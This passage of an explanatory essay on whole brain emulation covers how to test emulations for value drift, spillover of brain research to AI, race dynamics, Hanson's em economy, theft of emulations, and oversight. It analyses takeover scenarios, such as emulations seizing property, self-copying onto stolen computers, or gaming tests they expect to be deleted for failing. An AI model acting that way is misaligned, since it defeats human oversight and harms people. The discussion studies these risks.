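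Short behavioural tests would be far cheaper, but they would miss slow changes, and even a frozen emulation might pass them. Running a thousand copies for an hour would show how Ruth reacts to a thousand situations, but each copy would have only an hour to change. An emulation that expected people to delete it for failing would also have a good reason to give the answers they wanted. A test can give an emulation pretend authority, but few people behave in an exercise exactly as they would after ten years in charge.

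Researchers could start gathering better evidence with animals. A participant in the moonshot discussion suggests testing whether an uploaded worm remembers a way of searching for food that it learned before the upload. Researchers could then teach the emulation something new and compare it, over a normal lifespan, with living worms that had the same training. They could also change a simulated receptor as a drug would, and check whether the emulation's behaviour changed as a drugged animal's does. Passing tests that nobody had used to adjust the emulation would be good evidence that the model reproduced the causes of the worm's behaviour. Similar results in mice over months, including in how they treat their young and their companions, would make it more plausible that a human emulation would keep its attachments.

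With human emulations, researchers would have to predict how an unedited emulation would change over several years, including years when it had more power and less company, and then check those predictions. To show that enhancement was safe, they would also need edited copies that became smarter over many rounds of enhancement while their values changed no more than those of unedited copies. Some of this evidence would be hard to collect ethically, because testing how an emulated person copes with years of isolation would mean isolating someone for years.

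## Does research on brain emulation speed up AI?

Research on brain emulation could make the world more dangerous even if nobody ever uploads a human being, because AI developers can use the same discoveries. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called this kind of link a "technology coupling", meaning that progress on one technology tends to bring about another. He worried that a push for emulation might instead produce brain-inspired AI, built by developers who had learned some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's values. He thought this might be more dangerous than either emulation or AI developed without neuroscience.

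### How partial success could help AI developers

The parts of an emulation will become possible at different times. Researchers can study a mouse before a human, and a neuron's fast electrical signals before the slow chemistry that changes its connections. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a fairly uniform structure, so a good model of one patch might work for much of the rest. Structures deep in the brain are more irregular and harder to reach. So for years, laboratories will probably be able to emulate parts of a brain but not a person.

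*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines these partial brain emulations to include anything that reproduces part of what makes human brains powerful, along with the tools and knowledge for making it. A simulation of a single neuron would count if it stayed accurate for long enough, even though it couldn't speak or think.

Suppose a laboratory publishes an accurate model of how a patch of mouse cortex learns. The laboratory is still far from emulating a person, because it has no human wiring map and no model of the deeper brain structures that produce human motives. But an AI company could use the model without emulating a person. It could make the patch many times larger, use ordinary AI components for the missing parts, and train the result on profitable work. The new system would have some of the brain's ability to learn but no particular reason to care about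 people.

One commenter on the post objected that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The post's author agreed that the mouse itself was not the danger but worried about what someone else could build from it.

The author concludes that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would be "quite bad", while solving nearly all of them would be very good. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from data. The author thinks a finished emulation would probably be worth its own risks. But most projects that make progress will stall partway, and even one that succeeds will have passed through the dangerous stage first, while AI companies were watching.

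Supporters of brain emulation have suggested several ways to keep the research from speeding up AI. A single large project could keep everything secret until it had a working emulation. The author finds that implausible for research that would take many years, because people change jobs and merely knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. A project could also try to copy brains without learning how they work, but tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which other people could study or train.

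Researchers might instead leave out the update rules so that AI developers gained nothing from them, but this would produce a frozen emulation. The author expects a copy that behaves like a person for only a minute to be about as useful as today's language models.

The author admits to being no expert in neuroscience and to having formed most of these opinions recently. History also offers little support for the argument, since AI developers have taken few ideas from brain research so far. The author thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't yet produced much worth taking. That is plausible, but it means the lack of past spillovers can't count against the argument, which makes the argument difficult to test.

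### Flourish and the demand for brain research

The argument assumes that AI developers would want partial results, and some do. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the start-up Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of the money. Other investors included Lux Capital and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. Flourish's founders are Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who sold an earlier company to Meta, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive.

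Flourish wants to study brains to build AI, not to upload anyone. The French report *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* describes its goal as discovering the fundamental algorithm of thought by experimenting on biological brains. The company plans to equip its own laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers think play a key part in processing information. It hopes to build AI that keeps learning as people use it and needs far less electricity than today's systems. The Russian-language article *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (bb.lv, 2026) reports that Reardon's target is an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less. It also describes the company's use of connectomics, the science of mapping connections between neurons.

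This funding round is more than ten times the LessWrong memo's estimate of annual world spending on brain emulation. Investors will evidently fund work on the brain's methods without any interest in copying a person. If an emulation laboratory published a better way to measure how neurons learn, Flourish would have the money and staff to use it.

The funding is much weaker evidence that the approach will work. Flourish acknowledged in June that it had no results yet, and it reportedly hopes for a breakthrough within five years. bb.lv reports that Bezos committed his first $50 million after a short presentation by video call, so his investment isn't evidence that anyone had examined the science closely. The brain may also have no single core algorithm, or may have one that works well in living cells but badly on computer chips.

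If Flourish found the brain's learning algorithm on its own, emulation research could become less harmful, because emulation laboratories would have little left to reveal. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that it might then make sense to race to build an emulation before anyone used the discovery to build a dangerous AI.

### Why mapping the brain might make AI safer

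Some brain research could help AI safety more than it helps AI developers. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this case for maps of the brain's wiring in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). His argument depends on a theory that the cortex and several other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have other jobs, including producing innate drives such as hunger and, he believes, the social instincts behind compassion.

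A wiring map of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has learned. Likewise, someone who copied all the numbers inside a trained language model would have the result of training but not the method. Scientists have also published a vast number of papers on the cortex. Byrnes therefore expects better maps to add only a little to what AI developers could learn about the cortex's algorithm.

Byrnes expects wiring maps to be much more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, because those regions contain many specialised circuits that researchers have to work out one at a time. Scientists have studied the hunger circuits well because of their link to obesity, but have neglected most of the others. In a 2026 comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he estimated that there are a few thousand such groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten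 more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first, though they would still need to do the detailed studies.

Byrnes worries that developers could understand the cortex before they understand these circuits. They might then have an algorithm powerful enough for AGI and want to give it a drive to be kind, but not know how. Research is currently heading that way because most neuroscientists with a talent for AI study the learning regions. Commercial competition also gives developers little reason to study compassion, since they can build AGI without understanding it.

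Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for public funding in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that today's cubic-millimetre maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think those circuits could help researchers design better reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour during training. Developers currently rely heavily on people's approval or disapproval of what a system does, which trains its outward behaviour. Partial progress towards emulation could have other benefits too. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience needed for emulation might lead to fast brain-computer interfaces much sooner, and that these might help with alignment.

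The benefits could still arrive too late. In a comment on Byrnes's 2023 essay, a software engineer who works on wiring maps at Princeton called a full map of the mouse brain within about a decade somewhat optimistic. A mouse map might not be enough, because Byrnes suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. In his 2026 comments, he mentions 2040 or 2050 as possible dates for a basic human map, which researchers might then need years to understand.

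Byrnes also defends only part of what emulation requires. If he knew only that someone was working on emulation, he would guess that the work was harmful, though he holds that view weakly. In his 2023 essay, he makes a version of the spillover argument. Once researchers understand most of how a brain learns, AI developers can substitute artificial components for the parts they don't understand. Emulation researchers can't do this without losing the person they are trying to copy, so the same knowledge would probably produce brain-inspired AGI first.

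### Could researchers copy a brain without learning how it works?

Sandberg and another emulation researcher, Randal Koene, have argued that work on emulation wouldn't necessarily reveal advances that AI developers could use. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports their discussion of this at a 2019 workshop run by the Carboncopies Foundation, which Koene founded to promote emulation. Wiley's own explanation is that researchers could learn how individual neurons behave and how to reproduce them without discovering the larger algorithms those neurons carry out. Similarly, a clerk can copy a page in a foreign language letter by letter without knowing what it means.

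Experience with AI gives this view some support. Developers can record every number inside a language model while it runs, but they still have no general theory of how it works. A brain model with 170 trillion synapses might be just as hard to understand.

Brain emulation research could speed up AI even if AI developers don't understand how the emulated tissue works. They could take a piece of emulated cortex that learns well, connect it to their own software and train the combination.

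Copying a brain without understanding it would also take a great deal of computing power. Byrnes points out that even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed if it had to simulate every transistor in the original machine. Programmers recreate old games by working out what the circuits do and leaving out the rest. A brain is vastly more complicated, so engineers would have strong reasons to look for similar shortcuts, and they would learn something about how brains work from each one they found. An unlimited budget might remove the need for shortcuts, but emulation projects are unlikely to have one.

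But according to Wiley, Koene also warned at the same workshop that emulation research might reveal the insights that make superintelligent AI possible. His conclusion with Sandberg is therefore only that useful discoveries might not follow.

### An estimate of one day

The LessWrong memo tries to calculate how much emulation research would speed up AI. Its author assumes that a new investment helps AI about as much as other neuroscience of the relevant kind:

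acceleration in years = s × I / N

Here, s is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, I is the investment, and N is annual world spending on neuroscience that could plausibly help AI. The author's central estimate for s is 3 per cent. An investment of $100 million is about 7 per cent of annual spending, so the estimated speed-up is 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or 0.8 days. The author's lowest and highest assumptions give 0.2 days and about four days.

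The low value of s comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in deep learning, the approach behind most modern AI. Only two depended directly on neuroscience: the original idea of an artificial neural network, and a type of network from 1989 that is good at recognising images. Five had a weak connection, and the other 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. What counts as a connection is a matter of judgement, but the list would have to be very wrong for $100 million of typical neuroscience to make a noticeable difference.

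The same formula gives about four days for Flourish's $500 million. That is probably too low if the company's approach works at all, because Flourish exists to turn discoveries about brains into AI, which most neuroscientists aren't trying to do.

An average of less than a day could also come from a small chance of a very large effect. If a neuroscience discovery would bring AGI five years closer, an emulation project with a 1 in 2,300 chance of causing it would bring AGI closer by an average of 0.8 days. With a 1 per cent chance, the average would be 18 days. The memo's author guesses that neuroscience as a whole has a 20 per cent chance of producing one breakthrough this large per decade. Nobody has good evidence about how much $100 million of emulation research would add to that chance. Critics can reasonably argue that a project trying to reproduce human learning is more likely to find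 the discovery than neuroscience in general.

The estimate also assumes that AI companies continue their own research. Under a moratorium on AI development, when emulation would be most useful, their contribution would fall and neuroscience could become a much larger source of progress. Inspectors would struggle to stop a small group from working out a new algorithm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats emulation research as a kind of covert AGI research that would weaken a ban from within. Governments that exempted emulation from a moratorium would therefore have to consider what its researchers were discovering as well as how many chips they were using.

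### The assumption that divides the two sides

Most of this disagreement depends on whether brains have an important ability that AI still lacks and that developers wouldn't soon discover on their own. If brains have no such ability, developers can't learn much from partial emulations. A commenter on the 2026 post argued similarly that AI companies are improving their systems without trouble, so leaks from emulation research hardly matter.

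Supporters of emulation want an uploaded person to increase their own intelligence and overtake existing AI. The post's author replied that this could work only if human brains still have some decisive advantage, and that researchers would have to put that advantage into a computer before the emulation is finished, at which point AI developers could take it.

This is a good objection to turning a person into a superintelligence. It is weaker against the plans to study an emulation's moral decisions or ask a trusted person to judge a few dangerous choices, because an emulation could do those things without being better than AI at anything. So if AI developers have nothing left to learn from brains, emulation research is fairly harmless, but it is useful only for tasks that don't require superior ability.

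Recent progress suggests AI developers can get far without learning more from brain research. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. Since then, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled every few months, which counts against his prediction but doesn't yet disprove it. Flourish's investors are betting that current AI still lacks something important, especially the ability to keep learning.

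Byrnes and the 2026 post's author agree that human brains can work out new ideas in a way that current AI can't, but they disagree about whether funders can identify the safe projects. The post's author compares funders to used-car buyers, who should go elsewhere if they can't tell which car is good, even though there may be a good one on the lot. People have often defended AI research by saying it would help safety more than it helped AI developers, and the post's author thinks the results have usually been bad. Byrnes is also suspicious of that defense but thinks funders should still judge each case, since anyone who refused even the smallest risk of speeding up AI could hardly publish anything on alignment.

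The author mainly wants to delay AGI for as long as possible, whereas Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it indefinitely and would accept a small risk of bringing it closer in return for real progress on alignment. Byrnes's argument is stronger for a project that maps only the hypothalamus, because AI developers would gain little from it. His argument doesn't extend to a full emulation project, which would eventually have to work out the learning rules of the cortex too.

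### When a push for emulation would pay

A push for emulation could be worthwhile even if spillovers are likely, as long as its chance of success is high enough. An example with invented numbers shows how high that chance would have to be.

Suppose that without a push, developers build purpose-built AI and there is a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If emulation comes first, there is a 5 per cent risk when it arrives and a 10 per cent risk later, when people and emulations build AI. Humanity has to survive both transitions, so the total risk is:

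1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

But the push might produce brain-inspired AI first, with a risk of 30 per cent. Let p be the chance that the push brings about emulation first, and q the chance that it brings about brain-inspired AI first. If it does neither, the risk stays at 20 per cent. Emulation would lower the risk by 5.5 percentage points and brain-inspired AI would raise it by 10, so the push reduces the risk overall only if:

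5.5 × p > 10 × q

The push would have to produce emulation first about 1.8 times as often as it produced brain-inspired AI first. For example, if it had a 1 per cent chance of producing emulation first, its chance of producing brain-inspired AI first would have to be below 0.55 per cent.

If only the risk of the later AI transition changes, from 10 to 15 per cent, the total risk with emulation rises to 19.25 per cent, which is hardly better than with no push. For the push to reduce the total risk, emulation would have to come first more than 13 times as often as brain-inspired AI. At 16 per cent, the push could never reduce it. The case for the push therefore depends heavily on emulated people making the later transition to AI much safer, and there is no evidence yet that they would.

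The required ratio would be hard to reach even with the original numbers. An emulation needs nearly every part to work, whereas brain-inspired AI needs only some of them. Purpose-built AI may well arrive before either. In that case, p and q are both close to zero, and the push mainly affects how soon AI arrives.

Supporters could improve the ratio by changing the order of the research. If they had a complete human wiring map before anyone understood how the cortex learns, the discovery of its learning algorithm would help them as well as AI developers. Byrnes thinks brain-inspired AGI would still come first, but that emulation might follow closely enough for strict secrecy and some luck to close the gap. He also gives reasons that emulation might take years longer. For example, the algorithm might run on chips in a form so different from the brain's that nobody could transfer a person's memories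 into it without losing some.

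## Would emulation calm the race to build AI or start a new one?

The invented figures for a push towards emulation were based on the assumption that emulated people would make the later arrival of AI much safer. One reason they might is that they could ease the pressure of the race to build it. Salamon points out that groups competing to build AI first are tempted to drop safety work, because they may lose if they stop to do it. A group with fast emulations might do that work and still keep its lead.

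### What a four-year lead would buy

Salamon's example is the nuclear bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. Suppose the leader in a future race has the same advantage, builds emulations first, and owns enough hardware to run them 1,000 times faster than a brain. Before the runner-up catches up, the leader's researchers would experience:

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

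At the speed-up of five that current estimates allow, the lead is worth much less:

4 years × 5 = 20 years

Twenty years of careful work could still make a large difference, but a six-month lead would provide only two and a half years.

Safety research also requires training and testing AI systems, and those experiments run at the speed of the computers. If one training run takes three months, a team with a four-year lead can do 16 in a row, whether its members experience four years, 20 years or 4,000. Faster researchers could plan each run better and study the results for longer, but at 1,000 times normal speed they would experience a 250-year wait for each result. The extra time would help most with mathematics and other work that people can do mainly in their heads.

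As with supervising AI, ordinary staff could do the same amount of work for much less money. The advantage of emulations is that one mind could follow a difficult line of thought for 20 years, which five people working side by side for four years can't do.

The argument also assumes that the leader keeps its lead. Rivals would have a strong reason to steal an emulated research team, since a stolen copy would have the team's knowledge. The leader could then lose a four-year advantage as soon as the copy was transferred.

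Even a leader with a secure lead might not spend the time on safety. Emulated researchers could use their 20 years to build a more powerful AI, and a leader who suspected that a rival was closer than it seemed might tell them to do so. The lead therefore improves safety only if the leader already wants safety and feels secure enough to wait.

Salamon gives other reasons to expect calmer competition. People could prepare some of the safeguards in advance, because an emulated human would be more familiar than an AI of unknown design. Emulated people might also live indefinitely, which could make them more cautious about disasters decades away. But a leader who never died could also stay in power indefinitely. Salamon concludes only that speeding up emulation is worth investigating.

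### Why rivals would race for emulation itself

The speed that makes a lead useful for safety would also frighten everyone else. A country with working emulations could copy its best engineers as soon as it had spare chips. Shulman cites economic models by Robin Hanson in which an economy of cheap emulations doubles every few weeks. With a doubling time of four weeks, an economy would double 13 times in a year and grow about 8,000-fold, so a rival that started a year late might never catch up.

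Shulman concludes that one nation could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power, and might then disarm the others. A government that expected this would have strong reasons to get emulations first, steal them, or attack before its rival grew too strong. The growth rates are doubtful, because a workforce that doubles every four weeks needs power stations, factories and chips to double just as fast. But governments that feared such growth could start a race even if the growth was impossible.

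If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, the fear would be misplaced, because each copy would cost far more than it earned. The danger depends on emulations becoming cheap and on how much computing power already exists when they do, which is called the hardware overhang.

If the world's computing power doubled every two years for 20 years after 2027, it could run about five million emulations instead of 5,000, even if emulations became no more efficient. If engineers also compressed each emulation to fit on 100 chips, the total would be a billion. Most of those chips would already be running something else, probably AI, so the owners of emulations would have to outbid the current users or take the chips by force.

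Governments might get little warning before emulation arrives. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology that someone else built. The burglar gets nothing until the lock opens, and then gets everything at once. Bostrom argued that the amount of warning depends on which requirement is met last. If it is computing power, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and outsiders will have time to react. If it is an understanding of how neurons behave, one discovery could turn stored scans and idle chips into a large workforce.

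### Wages, and what workers would give up

Businesses would compete over emulations too. Hanson described the likely result in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his term for an emulation). His recorded talk *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023) sets out the same method of assuming that emulations are affordable and applying ordinary supply and demand. He predicts a transition, lasting less than a decade, to an economy of very fast emulations who earn roughly what they need to exist.

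Suppose a compressed emulation of Ruth, the bridge engineer, runs on ten chips for $20 an hour, while bridge engineers earn $200 an hour. Her owner can make another copy and keep the difference, and so can the owners of other emulated engineers. Each new copy pushes wages down and the rent on chips up, until another copy would earn no more than it cost. Biological engineers would have to accept the same wage. If chips kept getting cheaper, that wage would eventually fall below what a person needs for food and housing.

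Small differences between workers would then decide who could afford to keep running. At $20 an hour, Ruth's chips cost $480 a day whether or not she works. If she works ten hours and spends the rest of the day sleeping, reading and seeing friends, she has to earn $48 for each hour of work. A copy that only works and sleeps eight hours can accept $30. An owner who starts a rested copy for every task, and deletes it before it gets tired, can accept $20. Because time with friends raises the wage a worker needs, competition could remove friendship from working life even if no employer objected to it.

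According to Shulman, Bostrom warned in his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" that unrestrained competition between emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. Shulman adds that owners might have to adopt edits that risked insanity or changed values, because a group that refused could fall behind and become unable to pay for its own hardware. Careful experimenters might avoid value drift in individual emulations, but competition could still cause it across a whole population by putting anyone who took such care at a disadvantage.

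A government could limit copying or set a minimum wage for emulations. Shulman thinks such rules could be expensive and that a country without them might grow much faster. Other countries would then have to abandon their rules or lose power, so competition over wages could turn into competition between states.

Hanson expects some biological humans to survive in this economy by living on income from investments in it. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, because cleverer uploads should be able to find a way to take the income, leaving people dependent on the uploads' charity. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) considers the reasoning in Hanson's book not very rigorous, even if emulations are possible.

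In a follow-up on Econlib, Caplan puts a number on the danger. If each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, he argues, the chance in each human year is about 40 per cent. The calculation works if about 100 generations pass in a year:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Hanson conceded in reply that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that people would survive the year or two the period might last, and that he could say little about what came afterwards.

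But Caplan's figure depends heavily on speed. If a generation lasts ten years of an emulation's own time, fitting 100 generations into a year requires a speed-up of 1,000. At a speed-up of five, a generation would take two years, and the same assumption would give a risk of about 0.25 per cent a year, or 22 per cent over a century. That risk is still serious, but the slower pace would give people time to notice a problem and change the law.

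Caplan also thinks Hanson greatly overstates how well emulations would live. He asks why their makers wouldn't threaten them with hunger to make them work. If makers did this, emulations would have a good reason to revolt.

### When copies act together

The cheapest worker in the wage example is a copy that accepts deletion after every task. An emulation that wanted to go on living would resist, so Shulman expects competition to favour those that don't mind being deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

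Some people may already hold views that would let them accept deletion as emulations. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for their country.

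Even a selfish founder might produce a loyal group. If Ruth cares only about her own future and is about to become two copies, she will care equally about both. She will therefore want each copy to care about the other, and would have a reason to train that loyalty into them.

Deletion would also keep a group united. Its managers could test one saved emulation thoroughly, run copies of it briefly, and replace them before new experiences changed their loyalties. Managers could trust these copies not to sell themselves to a competitor, so the group could profit from an expensive improvement without depending on patents. Shulman thinks that in an unregulated market, these advantages could easily let such groups outbid independent emulations for hardware and become most of the emulated population.

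In his most alarming example, a country can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. People who value their own lives would be horrified by those odds, but a superorganism might accept them because it could restore the lost copies from saved files once it had captured or built enough computers. Deterrence, which relies on fear of retaliation, would then be much weaker. However, the example leaves out any biological citizens, who could not be restored and would presumably oppose the attack.

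In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker might fill a range of jobs and cooperate somewhat more easily, but he doubts they would form groups large enough to run the world. In evolution and business, close agreement about values is common in small groups and much rarer in large ones. Shared values also don't guarantee coordinated action, since people who want the same thing can still get in each other's way.

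Hanson also identifies a drawback of resetting copies. If one copy of Ruth spends a year working on tunnels and another spends it on dams, there may be no easy way to combine what they learn in one mind. A group that keeps returning to the original Ruth loses both kinds of expertise. If it lets the copies specialise, their values may also diverge, and it would have to spend resources detecting and correcting the differences.

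He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits without self-sacrifice. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property law anyway, to stop other groups from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same law between copies of one person would require little extra effort.

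This reply is convincing for business, where specialised knowledge is valuable and courts can enforce agreements. It is less convincing for police work or guarding a ruler, where an employer may want thousands of identical people who never change their minds. Shared values alone would not be enough, since copies of a fierce individualist would make a poor army. A commenter on Hanson's post adds that the group would need to value loyalty to a chain of command, but could disagree about nearly everything else.

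Groups of copies could also help rival countries trust each other. Shulman imagines two governments that want to ban a dangerous technology but suspect each other of cheating. Each government chooses someone it trusts, and copies of these people form a joint inspection team. The team runs inside an open-source program designed to prevent tampering. The team's messages are short and public, so no inspector can hide a code in them, and every inspector can raise the alarm independently. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state makes them forget any military secrets they have seen.

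That last guarantee, which no human inspector can offer, could make governments more willing to open their laboratories. Shulman suggests that enough agreements of this kind might produce a "singleton", a single authority able to control competition everywhere. He recognises that this would replace one risk with another, since a world authority with bad values could be permanent. The scheme also depends on computers that neither government can secretly alter.

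### Earlier arrival, stored scans and stolen computers

Whether emulation leads to a sudden struggle for power or a gradual change may depend on which problems researchers solve first. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that an earlier arrival would probably be safer. Computers would be slower then, so the first emulations would be fewer or slower and would change the world more gradually.

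This is sound as a warning about hardware overhang, but the date matters less than how much computing power is available compared with what one emulation needs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many histories with different assumptions about funding, scanning, neuroscience and hardware. Emulations that arrived early were more likely to need only a coarse model of the brain, while those that arrived late were more likely to have lacked computing power. Late emulations could therefore spread slowly if each needed so much hardware that very few could run at first, and early ones could spread fast if a simple model was enough.

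Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because the first population of emulations would be larger. Suppose laboratories learn to scan brains ten years before anyone can turn a scan into a working mind. Hundreds of volunteers might have scans in storage by then, and all of them could start running soon afterward. If understanding came first, the early population could consist of thousands of copies of the first person scanned. A more varied population would make it harder for one person's copies to gain control.

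However, chips could also accumulate during those ten years. The varied population might then appear all at once, the sudden change that an early arrival was supposed to prevent. Some of the stored scans might be useless if they missed a molecule whose importance nobody yet understood. Eckersley and Sandberg say this prediction depends more on the scenario than their preference for an early arrival does.

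Eckersley and Sandberg's other main concern is theft. A thief who copies an emulation gets a trained worker without paying for the training, and one who breaks into other people's computers gets machines to run it on. Emulated hackers could use stolen machines to run more copies of themselves, which could then steal more machines. If 100 hackers doubled their number every week, there would be more than 100,000 after ten weeks. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take that time. Their tentative advice to develop emulation in the open also depends on whether owners can enforce those rights.

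If emulations are as large as current estimates suggest, they would be difficult to steal. Copying a two-petabyte file over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly three weeks, which gives defenders time to notice. To run the emulation at normal speed, the thief would also need 20,000 chips in one place. Each step has to finish within 0.1 milliseconds, but computers scattered across the internet usually take several milliseconds to exchange a message.

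Compression would remove much of this protection against theft. An eight-terabyte emulation would take less than two hours to copy and could run on 100 chips. Compression would therefore make emulated workers both affordable and much easier to steal, so their owners would need better security just as emulations became useful.

### Three dangers, with and without advanced AI

These scenarios involve different kinds of danger. People lose control if emulations act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them. Power becomes concentrated if emulations obey only a few people or their copies. States could go to war over emulation even if each government were democratic and fully controlled its own emulations.

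People could lose control to emulations even if nobody builds a purpose-built AI. Shulman describes Bostrom's fear that an emulation might learn to enhance its own intelligence, use each gain to find the next, and force its values on the world. A large population of unenhanced emulations could also take over, as Caplan supposes in his calculation. Both possibilities are worse than having no such technology, because biological people can't copy or edit themselves. But a few dozen emulations that each fill a data centre would be fairly easy to switch off.

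If purpose-built AI is already ahead, an escaped emulation would have to compete with faster and cheaper systems, so it would add little to the danger from AI and might be more of a victim than a threat. A thread on the Orion's Arm fiction forum, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, makes the reasonable point that a highly capable AI would probably find it easy to hack or enslave an emulation. This would seriously weaken any plan to have emulated people supervise AI, because the AI could attack the program its supervisor runs on.

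Emulation could make dictators and monopolies much harder to dislodge. Shulman describes an army, civil service and police force made up of copies of one reliable person, perhaps with one copy watching each resident. A government could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to maintain permanent totalitarian rule. At 20,000 chips per copy, watching ten million people would take 200 billion chips, about 2,000 times the number forecast for the end of 2027, so this too would have to wait for emulations that need far fewer chips.

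An ambitious ruler might also make a poor template, since the copies would probably want to rule as well. A devoted subordinate would be more useful to copy. If advanced AI already existed, the ruler could use it for surveillance at far lower cost, and emulation would add little labour. Emulation might still provide a trusted person to check the AI systems, or a successor who thought exactly as the ruler did. A few emulations could fill either role, so the high price would matter less.

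Emulation could give governments new reasons to attack each other. A government might strike because it expected a rival's emulated economy to leave it behind. *The Age of Em* suggests that emulations might live in a few giant cities, and Scientific American points out that a few large bombs could then kill nearly all of them. This vulnerability might tempt leaders to strike first. Backups stored elsewhere would preserve the emulated people, but an attack would still destroy the computers they ran on.

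If purpose-built AI is ahead, states will already be competing over it, and an expensive emulation project won't change the balance of power much. Shulman (2010) applied the argument about groups of copies to AI programs as well, in an Oxford seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. AI systems might form such groups more easily, because their developers can try to leave out any wish to survive. Competition would also push wages down to the cost of AI labour, even if no one ever ran an emulation.

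Under a moratorium on AI, emulation could become the most powerful kind of digital labour that states were still allowed to develop. Governments that had agreed to stop racing for AI might then race for emulation instead. So although a moratorium gives emulated people their best chance of being useful, it would need to limit emulation as well.

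## What oversight and transparency would have to be built in?

Limits on emulation work only if inspectors can tell what an emulation is, how many copies exist and what those copies are likely to do. These checks seem easy because an emulation is software. The owner of Ruth's emulation could stop it at any instant, read every number in it and run the same minute again, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

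But the numbers aren't labelled with what they mean. An inspector who looked at one synapse a second would need more than five million years to get through 170 trillion of them, and would end up with only a list of strengths. A single synapse might help store the memory of the footbridge collapsing, the smell of a kitchen, or both. Its role depends on thousands of other synapses, whose roles depend on thousands more.

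### What inspectors could learn from the inside

Inspectors would learn more from experiments. They could restore the emulation to the moment when the client asks for approval by Friday, silence one group of simulated neurons, and see whether Ruth still refuses. If she gives in, that group matters to her refusal, at least in that conversation. The same neurons might do something different when her daughter is asking, and nobody could test every conversation she might have.

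Developers of language models have the same problem. They can read every number in a model, and they have found patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable subjects and attitudes. They can change what the model writes by strengthening or weakening one of these patterns, but they still can't list all of a model's goals.

According to the memo that priced an emulation at $40,000 an hour, people can nevertheless see much more inside a language model than inside an emulated brain. One good reason to agree is that engineers chose the layout of a language model, so they know which calculation feeds into which, whereas nobody designed the layout of a brain. Another is that experiments on language models are cheap. A model can write a short document for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at the memo's price, so researchers can afford to repeat a test on a model thousands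 of times.

But inspectors of an emulation could use what doctors know about injuries to particular parts of the brain, and they could ask people who had worked with Ruth for thirty years. The memo is probably right about the machinery, but it's less clear that a language model's behaviour is easier to predict. An inspector can't look inside either one and certify its motives, so oversight would have to depend on tests, records and limits on what owners may do.

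Researchers have published proposals for testing whole brain emulation on animals and for choosing the first human volunteer, and they have written about secure computers and open data. Other safeguards are inferences from the dangers of value drift, theft and competition: a record of every change, a register of copies, limits on editing, and reviewers who can stop the work.

### Testing the method on animals

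Scanning destroys the brain, so a laboratory that failed to record an important molecule would discover the mistake only after Ruth was dead. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish and flies. Researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals to find out which details a faithful model needs. The field has no standard tests for this yet, and the survey calls for tests that cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as predictions of brain activity.

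A model can often predict the next second of a brain recording by continuing the pattern of the last one. Predicting the effect of silencing a neuron is harder, because the old pattern no longer holds. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper on brain-inspired software, lists four things to compare with a real brain: the model's structure, the job each part does, the features of its neural activity, and the performance of the whole. It also suggests damaging the software on purpose and checking whether the effects resemble those of a brain injury. Structure and performance are the easiest to check across a whole system, but a frozen emulation could do well on both in a short test.

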